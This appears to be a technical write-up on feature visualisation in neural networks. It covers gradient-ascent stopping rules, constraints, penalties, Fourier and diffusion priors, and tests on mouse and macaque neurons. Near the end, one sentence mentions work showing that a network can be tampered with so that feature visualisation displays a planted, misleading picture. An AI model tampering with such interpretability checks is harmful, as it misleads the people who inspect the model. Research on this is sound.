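In the false-stop example, runs that start at 89° and 91° are 2.4° apart after one round. If both continue, they end at 0° and 180°, where the images are exact negatives with equal activations. The angle between the final images is therefore informative only if it is much smaller than the angle between the starts. It makes sense to use one of the other tests to end each run, and agreement between runs to decide whether another restart is worthwhile.

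### Keeping the best image

With a fixed step size and random transformations, the image keeps moving around a maximum, so the last image may not be the best. The program can store the image with the highest activation so far and return it at the end. It should measure the activation after the projection, since a point outside C may have a higher activation than any permitted image.

The activation of a randomly transformed copy is an unreliable way to tell which image is best. Suppose 1,000 images near the end of a run are equally good, each with a mean activation of 10 under the transformations, and each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest reading will be about 13.2, only because that image happened to get a favourable transformation.

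Measuring the activation of the untransformed image removes this noise but requires an extra forward pass. Measuring it only every tenth round would make the added computation negligible. However, patterns aligned with the network's pixel grid, such as the checkerboards that random shifts suppress, can raise this activation. If that matters, the program can instead average the activation over a small set of transformations chosen once and used for every image.

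Noise disrupts the gain test in a similar way. Near a maximum, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 0.001, the difference f(x′) − f(x) falls below ε in about half the rounds, so the run could stop at any point. If the test uses the absolute difference instead, only about one round in 1,800 passes, and ten in a row almost never do. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes using four random crops of the image in each step. Averaging over four crops would only halve the noise, so a program with random transformations should apply the gain test to the separate, noise-free measurements.

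### Published step counts

Published runs differ in length by a factor of more than 1,000. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses 100 steps to visualise groups of neurons. The longest runs come from inversion, which searches for an image that reproduces a given set of activations. For example, *Hypersolid* (Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo, 2026) enlarges an image in stages from 28 × 28 pixels to 224 × 224, with 4,000 steps at each of five sizes, or 20,000 in all. The model metamers also come from inversion.

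| Work | Steps | Step rule | Limit on the image | Projects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 20 | Normalised, η = 0.1 | Pixels between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* | 100 | Adam | Random transformations | No |
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski | 100 | Learning rate 0.05 | Penalties | No |
| *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* | 100 to 1,000 | Raw gradient, η = 10 | Norm of 30, range of the training movie | Yes |
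| *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* | 400 | Gradient ascent | Penalties, random shifts | No |
| Ding and colleagues | 1,000 | Blurred gradient, η = 1 | Mean of 0, contrast of 0.25 | Yes |
| *Feature Visualization* | 2,560 | Adam, 0.05 | Random transformations | No |
| *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* | 3,000 + 500 (GoogLeNet) | Adam, then L-BFGS | Sigmoid keeps pixels between 0 and 1 | No |
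| Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo | 4,000 per size | Adam, 0.05 | Smoothness penalty, random shifts, occasional blur | No |
| *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* | 24,000 | Length at most 1, halved every 3,000 steps | None beyond the step limit | No |

The number of steps means little without their length. The steps for the model metamers can add up to a distance of almost 6,000, compared with 2 for Dai and colleagues' gradient steps.

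### Stopping early as a hidden constraint

If C is convex and each step has length at most η, stopping after T rounds limits the search to the part of C within Tη of the starting image. On a sphere of radius 64, with normalised steps of 0.1 and a gradient that never points inward, each round turns the image by at most 0.09°, so turning it by 90° would take at least 1,000 rounds.

Stopping early also affects some patterns more than others. Consider an objective with a single peak at a,

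f(x) = −½ Σ μᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ)²,

and start at zero without a constraint. After T rounds, component i has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − ημᵢ)^T of the distance to its peak. If we instead subtract a penalty of (κ/2)‖x‖² and run to convergence, it covers μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ). The two are similar when κ is about 1/(ηT), as the following values for η = 0.5, T = 20 and κ = 0.1 show.

| μᵢ | Stopped after 20 rounds | Penalty, run to convergence |
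|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% |

In both cases, the patterns that affect the activation least stay close to their starting values. If visual noise grows more slowly than the recognisable pattern, stopping early will keep the noise out of the image.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski's tests on a diffusion model suggest that continuing after convergence can degrade the image. They tried four learning rates, from 0.001 to 0.1, each with 100, 200, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, on two channels and two autoencoder features. The lowest rate did not converge within 200 steps. Rates of 0.05 and 0.1 converged within 100 steps, and running them for 1,000 or 2,000 steps added visible high-frequency artefacts.

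For one channel, 100 steps at a rate of 0.05 or 0.1 gave clear hills and trees, and 1,000 steps at 0.01 also gave a coherent picture. The rate times the number of steps is 5, 10 and 10 for these pictures, at most 0.2 for the runs that did not go far enough, and at least 50 for those with artefacts. This fits the idea that the total distance matters more than the number of steps, but the evidence comes from only four units, and the pictures were judged by eye.

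*Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* also shows images at successive step counts, and warns that too many steps make them look "blown out". Fixing the norm or contrast would prevent at least the part of this effect caused by rising contrast. Long runs need not spoil an image if other limits control the noise. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit's image developing from noise over 2,048 steps, using random transformations and a distance metric that favours natural frequencies.

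None of these comparisons uses a projection onto a fixed norm, so they do not show how much early stopping helps the projected loop. A direct test would keep the usual constraint but replace the step budget with a projection onto a ball of radius Tη around the starting image, then run for thousands of rounds. If the picture stayed legible, the limit on distance would explain the benefit. If noise appeared anyway, the benefit would come from stopping before the slower patterns had time to grow.

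## Results on trained networks, and the alternatives to projection

Projected gradient ascent can return an image that looks like noise even when the run starts from a good point, converges and stops at the right time. This often happens on ordinary image classifiers when the only constraint is on the norm or the range of pixel values. A better optimiser won't fix it if the noisy image activates the unit more than any recognisable image of the same norm.

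### Why a norm limit lets noise through

If the gradient points outwards at a maximum on a sphere, the image is a rescaled copy of the gradient, so any fine, irregular pattern in the gradient also appears in the image.

The norm does not discourage such patterns, because it treats coarse and fine waves equally, whereas photographs have most of their energy in coarse waves. Suppose a typical photograph contains a coarse wave of strength 10 and a fine wave of strength 1, and a unit adds them with weights of 1 and 3 respectively. If both waves are positioned to activate the unit most strongly, the photograph gives an activation of 10 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 13, mostly from the coarse wave.

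The best image with the same norm, 10.05, is proportional to the weights. Its strengths are 3.18 and 9.53, and its activation is 31.8. The fine wave accounts for 1% of the photograph's squared norm but 90% of the best image's.

A box limit can make the noise worse, because it gives a pixel with a weight of 0.001 as much contrast as one with a weight of 10.

Ordinary training may leave large weights on fine waves because those waves are weak in photographs and so have little effect on accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) reports a result that fits this account. A standard ResNet-50 classified 76% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, but only 0.13% when an attack could change each photograph by an L2 norm of up to 3. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a norm of 3 is a root-mean-square change of about two brightness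 levels out of 255. The network's scores thus respond strongly to changes that a person would barely notice, and gradient ascent finds such changes.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the search. For each training photograph, an inner loop looks for the small change that most increases the classifier's error, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed photograph. Engstrom and colleagues limited the change to a norm of 3 and used seven inner steps of size 0.5.

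The two-wave example suggests why this could also improve the pictures. An attacker with a norm budget of 1 can change the unit's activation by at most the norm of its weights, √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. The photograph's activation of 13 is 4.1 times as large. If training removes the fine weight, the activation falls to 10 and the attacker's maximum effect to 1, so the ratio rises to 10.

The ratio is highest when the weights have the same 10-to-1 proportions as the waves in the photograph. The best image on a sphere then has those proportions too. Real networks are far from linear, and Engstrom and colleagues did not test this explanation.

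They did test how the pictures differ. They maximised single coordinates of the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 networks, taking 200 steps of size 1 from photographs, noise or plain grey. The permitted set was a ball of radius 1,000 around the starting image. If the steps were normalised, as in their training procedure, 200 of them could not move an image further than 200, so the projection had no effect. In any case, two colour images of 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1 are never more than 388 apart. The experiment was in effect gradient ascent with a limited number of steps.

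On the standard network, the final images often resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out. On the adversarially trained network, maximising a coordinate produced the same recognisable feature from different starting images. The test photographs that activated the coordinate most strongly also contained that feature. Random shifts and rotations improved the pictures from VGG16, another standard network, but Engstrom and colleagues, judging by eye, still found them much less clear than those from the adversarially trained network.

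Adversarial training only helps someone who can choose the network. A picture from an adversarially trained network does not explain a standard network, because their weights differ. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unmodified ImageNet photographs from 76% to 58%.

### Images for neurons in the mouse visual cortex

Experiments on animals can test whether an image optimised on a model of a neuron also excites the real neuron. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker and Sinz recorded more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice. They trained convolutional networks to predict the neurons' responses to photographs, optimised an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse, and showed the images to the same mice on later days.

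Each search started from Gaussian noise and used three measures to reduce fine noise. It averaged the gradient over four networks with different initial weights, which would halve any noise that is independent between the networks. It then weakened the high frequencies in the gradient with a low-pass filter, whose strength the researchers chose by eye. Finally, it blurred the image after every step, less strongly as the search went on.

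The researchers did not use projection to hold the contrast fixed during the search. They matched the images' mean brightness and contrast afterwards, which made the comparison fair but did not guarantee the best image at the final contrast. For example, the best image for the quadratic neuron from the section on constraint sets changes with the radius. Its best image at norm 10, rescaled to norm 0.1, gives an activation of only 0.025, about a quarter of the 0.101 possible at that norm. The loss would be smaller for a neuron whose preferred pattern depends less on contrast.

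The optimised images contained sharp corners, checkerboards, dotted textures and curved strokes, as well as the Gabor patterns described in textbooks. The researchers compared these images with several alternatives. One was the neuron's linear filter, obtained by running the same search on a model without the nonlinear functions between its layers. They tested the linear filter in all five mice and the other alternatives in one mouse.

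| Alternative image | Neurons | Stronger response to the optimised image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, masked to the same region | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, unmasked | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The optimised images therefore activate neurons in both the brain and the model, although for most individual neurons the advantage over the linear filter was too small to be significant. The proportions in the table may be lower for neurons in general, because Walker and Sinz took neurons that both models predicted reasonably well, then selected those for which the nonlinear model had the largest advantage.

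### Images for neurons in macaque V4

Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, apply a similar approach to more than 1,200 neurons in two macaques. Their search does include a projection. After each step it blurs the image slightly, scales it down to a norm of 25 if its norm is larger, and clips the pixels to the range a screen can show. The permitted set is therefore the intersection of a ball and a box. The methods section gives 1,000 rounds per search, but a figure caption gives 100.

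The radius of 25 is smaller than the usual choice, the average norm of the data. The researchers standardised the pixel values before measuring the norm, so a typical image of 100 × 100 pixels has a norm of about 100. They chose 25 because the optimised images then had darkest and brightest values similar to those of the training photographs. A smaller radius makes sense if the preferred pattern covers only part of the image, since a small pattern with the full norm of a photograph would have extreme contrast.

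For the full dataset, they also optimised a transparency mask with each image. In every round, the program placed the image over a random photograph and gave it a higher score the more it excited the model neuron and the more of the photograph it left visible. The mask separates the parts of the image that matter to the neuron from the rest, which a norm limit alone does not do. The norm limit still applied to the image under the mask.

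The optimised images included fur-like textures, grids, curves and eye-like shapes. To test them, the researchers showed one monkey optimised images alongside the seven best patches from 5,000 photographs, matched in size, position and contrast. Across 55 neurons, the optimised images produced significantly stronger responses on average.

The search was less reliable than in the mouse study, where different starting points gave stable images. Willeke and colleagues ran 50 searches for each of 889 well-predicted neurons, and only 44% of the searches reached at least 90% of the neuron's highest predicted response.

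They also report that the pictures closely resemble feature visualisations from an image classifier. The model could explain part of this resemblance, because it passes each image through a ResNet-50 already trained to classify photographs, and only a small final stage is fitted to each neuron. This ResNet-50 had been mildly adversarially trained, so the study doesn't show how legible the images would be with a standard network and the norm limit alone. In its assessment, the journal calls the evidence "generally solid" but asks for more controls on the modelling choices.

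### Penalties

A penalty replaces the permitted set with a cost. The program leaves out the projection and climbs the objective

f(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where the user chooses λ. In a ReLU network without biases, f(ax) = a·f(x), so it is easy to work out how this differs from a fixed norm. Write x = ru, where r is the size of the image and u is a direction of length 1. The objective becomes

r f(u) − λr².

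For any direction with a positive response f(u), this is highest at

r = f(u)/(2λ),

where the objective equals f(u)²/(4λ). That value rises with f(u), so the best direction is the one with the highest f(u), exactly as under a fixed norm. The penalty therefore gives the same pattern, noise included, at a different contrast.

The contrast now varies between units. With λ = 0.1, a unit whose best response on the unit sphere is 2 gets an image of norm 10, and one whose best response is 6 gets an image of norm 30. Their activations are 20 and 180, so the second unit looks nine times as responsive, although it is only three times as responsive to images of equal norm. Rescaling both images to the same norm before comparing them removes this distortion.

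With the penalty, ascent stops where g = 2λx. The user fixes the multiplier λ in advance, and the norm of x depends on the unit. On a sphere, the user fixes the norm instead, and the multiplier depends on the unit.

For neurons with a quadratic response, the penalty can remove a poor local maximum. The earlier neuron with two maxima on the unit circle has H diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and b = (0.5, 0). With λ = 1.75, leaving out the constant, the penalised objective is

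−0.25x₁² − 1.25x₂² + 0.5x₁.

This has a single peak at (1, 0), the better of the two maxima on the circle, so gradient ascent with a small enough step size reaches it from any starting point. But the user has to find the right λ. At λ = 2 the best image has norm 0.5, at λ = 1.6 it has norm 2.5, and at λ = 1.5 or below there is no best image because the objective grows without limit. In a ReLU network without biases, the penalty doesn't help in this way, because every local maximum on the sphere has a counterpart in the penalised problem.

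Removing the noise requires a penalty that differs between waves. For a weighted sum, a wave with weight W and penalty λ ends up with strength W/(2λ). If the fine wave in the two-wave example has a penalty of 1 and the coarse wave a penalty of 0.1, their strengths are 1.5 and 5, and the picture becomes mostly coarse. But the ratio between the waves now depends on the penalties as well as on the unit.

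Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this dependence in terms of probability. Maximising f(x) − λR(x), for any penalty R, finds the most probable image under a density proportional to

e^(f(x)) × e^(−λR(x)).

The second factor acts as an assumption about which images are likely before we consider the unit. For R = ‖x‖², it is the density of Gaussian noise with independent pixels. Under that assumption, fine noise is as likely as a smooth picture of the same norm, so this penalty doesn't discourage fine noise.

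### Changes of variable

A change of variable writes the image as a function that can only produce permitted images, and then optimises the function's inputs without any constraint. To keep a pixel between 0 and 1, a program can set

x = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

and change v. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to v is the pixel's own derivative times x(1 − x). This factor is 0.25 at mid-grey but only 0.0099 at x = 0.99, so a pixel slows down as it approaches a bound and never quite reaches it.

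If a pixel starts at 0.5 with a constant derivative of 1 and η = 1, clipping sets it to 1 in the first round, while the sigmoid version takes about 107 rounds to reach 0.99 and about 1,010 to reach 0.999. If the derivative changes sign, the sigmoid version is just as slow to move the pixel away from the bound. Adam reduces this delay by enlarging the steps of variables with small gradients. Carlini and Wagner found little difference between clipping and a similar change of variable. The sigmoid does not reduce noise, because it permits the same images as the box, except those with pixels exactly at a bound.

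For the sphere, the change of variable is x = ρv/‖v‖. The gradient with respect to v is the tangential gradient times ρ/‖v‖. Each step is therefore perpendicular to v and lengthens it, which shortens later steps.

For f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ on the unit circle, again starting at (1, 0) with η = 1, the first step takes v to (1, 4). The image is then (0.243, 0.970), past the maximum at (0.6, 0.8), and its activation is 4.61. The second step raises the activation to 4.80, whereas the projected loop reached 4.999 after two steps. A smaller η would avoid the overshoot, so this comparison is weak evidence about which method is faster in general.

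MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation) fixes the Fourier magnitudes at values typical of photographs and optimises only the phase. This limits fine noise much more tightly than a norm constraint does, as the results for the two-wave unit show.

| Limit | Coarse wave | Fine wave | Fine wave's share of squared norm | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of 10.05 | 3.18 | 9.53 | 90% | 31.8 |
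| Penalty of 0.1 on both waves | 5 | 15 | 90% | 50 |
| Penalty of 0.1 on coarse, 1 on fine | 5 | 1.5 | 8% | 9.5 |
| Magnitudes fixed at 10 and 1 | 10 | 1 | 1% | 13 |

However, MACO can't remove a wave that has no effect on the unit. If the unit's weight for a wave is zero, the derivative with respect to the wave's phase is also zero, so the wave keeps its full strength and starting position. A strong coarse pattern in the picture may therefore be left over from the starting phases. Comparing runs with different starting phases would reveal this, because the leftover pattern would change.

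In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) use MACO to visualise the six neurons that contribute most to a classifier's prediction, and test whether the images preserve the features behind the prediction. They report a top-1 accuracy of 0.92 for ResNet-50, but only 0.11 for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

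Replacing the transformer's neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder raised accuracy to 0.99. MACO was the same in both cases, so the choice of unit probably caused the failure. On the convolutional networks, the autoencoder features lowered accuracy, to 0.83 for ResNet-50.

### Learned image models

Limits on waves or pixels describe photographs only roughly. A diffusion model can describe them in much more detail. In feature visualisation, it can either replace the projection or generate sets of images that excite the unit.

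Zhang and colleagues take the first approach. Their denoiser estimates the average of all the clean images that could have produced a given noisy one. If the clean images lie on or near some set, the denoiser moves an image towards that set, much as a projection does.

The effect is easiest to see when the clean data lie on a horizontal line through the origin and follow a normal distribution with variance 1. For noise of standard deviation σ, the denoiser sets the vertical component to zero and divides the horizontal one by 1 + σ². With σ = 0.5, it maps (2, 1) to (1.6, 0), whereas the true projection is (2, 0). With σ = 0.1, it gives (1.98, 0). Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for bounded convex sets, the error is at most a constant times σ.

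The order of the steps matters. Written for maximisation, each round of their method computes

x ← (1 − ε)x + ε × denoise(x + ηg),

where ε is between 0 and 1 and σ falls from round to round. Standard guidance adds the gradient after the denoising, so any part of the gradient that points away from the permitted images stays in the result. In the example, take x = (0, 0), g = (1, 1), η = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 1. Denoising last gives (0.8, 0), which is on the line. Adding the gradient last gives (1, 1), which is not.

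Their theory assumes a perfect denoiser whose training data represent the permitted set accurately. They tested the method on synthetic problems, motion planning and reinforcement learning, so its value for feature visualisation is still unknown. A denoiser trained on photographs would probably suppress noise well, but it could remove an unfamiliar pattern that the unit responds to.

Zhou and colleagues generate sets of images instead. Let p be the distribution of natural images. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they look for the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

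q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(βf(x)),

where a larger β gives a higher average activation. Each image keeps some of its natural probability, and images that excite the unit become more common. Zhou and colleagues call this a soft constraint, because single images may fall below the level. A hard cut-off would remove all images below a threshold and leave the rest in their natural proportions.

To draw images from this distribution, their program starts from noise, removes it step by step with a diffusion model, and adds a multiple of the gradient after each step. Differentiating the activation through the denoiser filters the gradient. In the line example, the gradient (1, 1) becomes (0.8, 0), so the update stays on the line even though the gradient is added after denoising.

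This sampler was compared with MACO on 100 features of the image model DINOv3, with both methods adjusted to produce similar activations (16.2 for the sampler and 16.5 for MACO). Four people, who did not know which method had made the images, rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept. On a scale from 1 to 4, the sampler averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. Two language models also rated the sampler higher, and the raters' descriptions of its images agreed somewhat more closely.

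This is good evidence that the sampler's images are easier to interpret, but weaker evidence that they explain the features better, because the raters did not have to predict how a feature would respond to new images. The comparison also held activations near those produced by the four ImageNet photographs that excited each feature most, so it does not show what the strongest possible stimulus looks like.

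A prior can dominate the picture even when it is accurate. In the two-wave example, suppose the prior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 for the coarse wave and 1 for the fine wave. The most probable image under the combined density then has coarse and fine strengths in the ratio 100 to 3, so the picture is almost entirely coarse even though the unit is three times as sensitive to the fine wave. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own method's preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that are important to how the model works.

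### Whether a maximum explains ordinary behaviour

Even if a search finds the global maximum under a well-chosen limit, the image may show little of what the unit does most of the time, as Berkes and Wiskott warned about their model neurons.

The best image can omit the pattern that contributes most to a neuron's average response. For example, a quadratic neuron may have response ½(3x₁² + x₂²), where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two patterns in the image. On any sphere, the best image consists entirely of the first pattern. If both strengths average zero in ordinary inputs, with variances of 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second, the patterns contribute 0.015 and 0.5 to the average response. The second pattern therefore accounts for 97% of it.

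Walker and Sinz found a related gap in mouse neurons. They used each optimised image as a linear filter to predict the neuron's responses to 100 test photographs, and compared its predictions with those of the neuron's own linear filter. The neuron's own filter predicted the responses better, although the optimised image usually produced the stronger response. They conclude that the optimised images exploit nonlinear behaviour and should not be read as filters.

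Strong responses were also rare. In the model, an average of 1.6% of 5,000 photographs produced more than half the response that the optimised image did, and 0.04%, about two photographs, produced more than three quarters. These neurons therefore respond to most photographs at levels far below the maximum.

Zhou and colleagues make a statistical version of the objection, which they call "typical-set mismatch". In high dimensions, the most probable image can look very different from a typical one. For example, let p be Gaussian noise with 10,000 independent pixels of variance 1, and let f be a weighted sum of the pixels. The most probable image under q is then a clean picture of the weights. If β is such that this picture has norm 5, a typical image drawn from q has a norm of about 100 and makes an angle of about 87° with the picture, yet its activation is the same on average.

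The most probable image isolates the pattern, while typical images show how it occurs alongside other content. For this unit, a researcher would learn more from the most probable image, because the pattern is too faint to see in any one sample. For a unit that responds to several unrelated things, a varied set of samples would probably be more useful.

Bareeva and colleagues demonstrated a further problem, which is that someone can deliberately tamper with a network so that feature visualisation produces a planted picture. The picture does excite the unit, but it misleads anyone who takes it as a summary of how the unit behaves on real data.

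Despite these objections, an optimised image still shows something that drives the unit. In a network, one forward pass confirms the activation. For neurons, confirming it takes an experiment. In both the mouse and macaque studies, the optimised images produced stronger responses on average than the best of 5,000 photographs, even after the researchers matched size, position and contrast.

Walker and Sinz report that the best photograph patches looked strikingly similar to the optimised images, so the optimised images were not entirely unlike what is seen in ordinary vision. This weakens the objection for those neurons, although two patterns can look alike and still differ in details that matter to the neuron.

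A feature visualisation shows only that the image is sufficient to excite the unit strongly. It doesn't show that the unit responds to nothing else, or that the rest of the network uses its response. Testing whether the network uses the response requires changing the network. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) first visualises an autoencoder feature of a ResNet-18 classifier, starting from noise, and obtains objects with the texture of a golf ball. It then edits the classifier's final weights to test what such features do. Suppressing the main feature for churches reduced the classifier's accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes.
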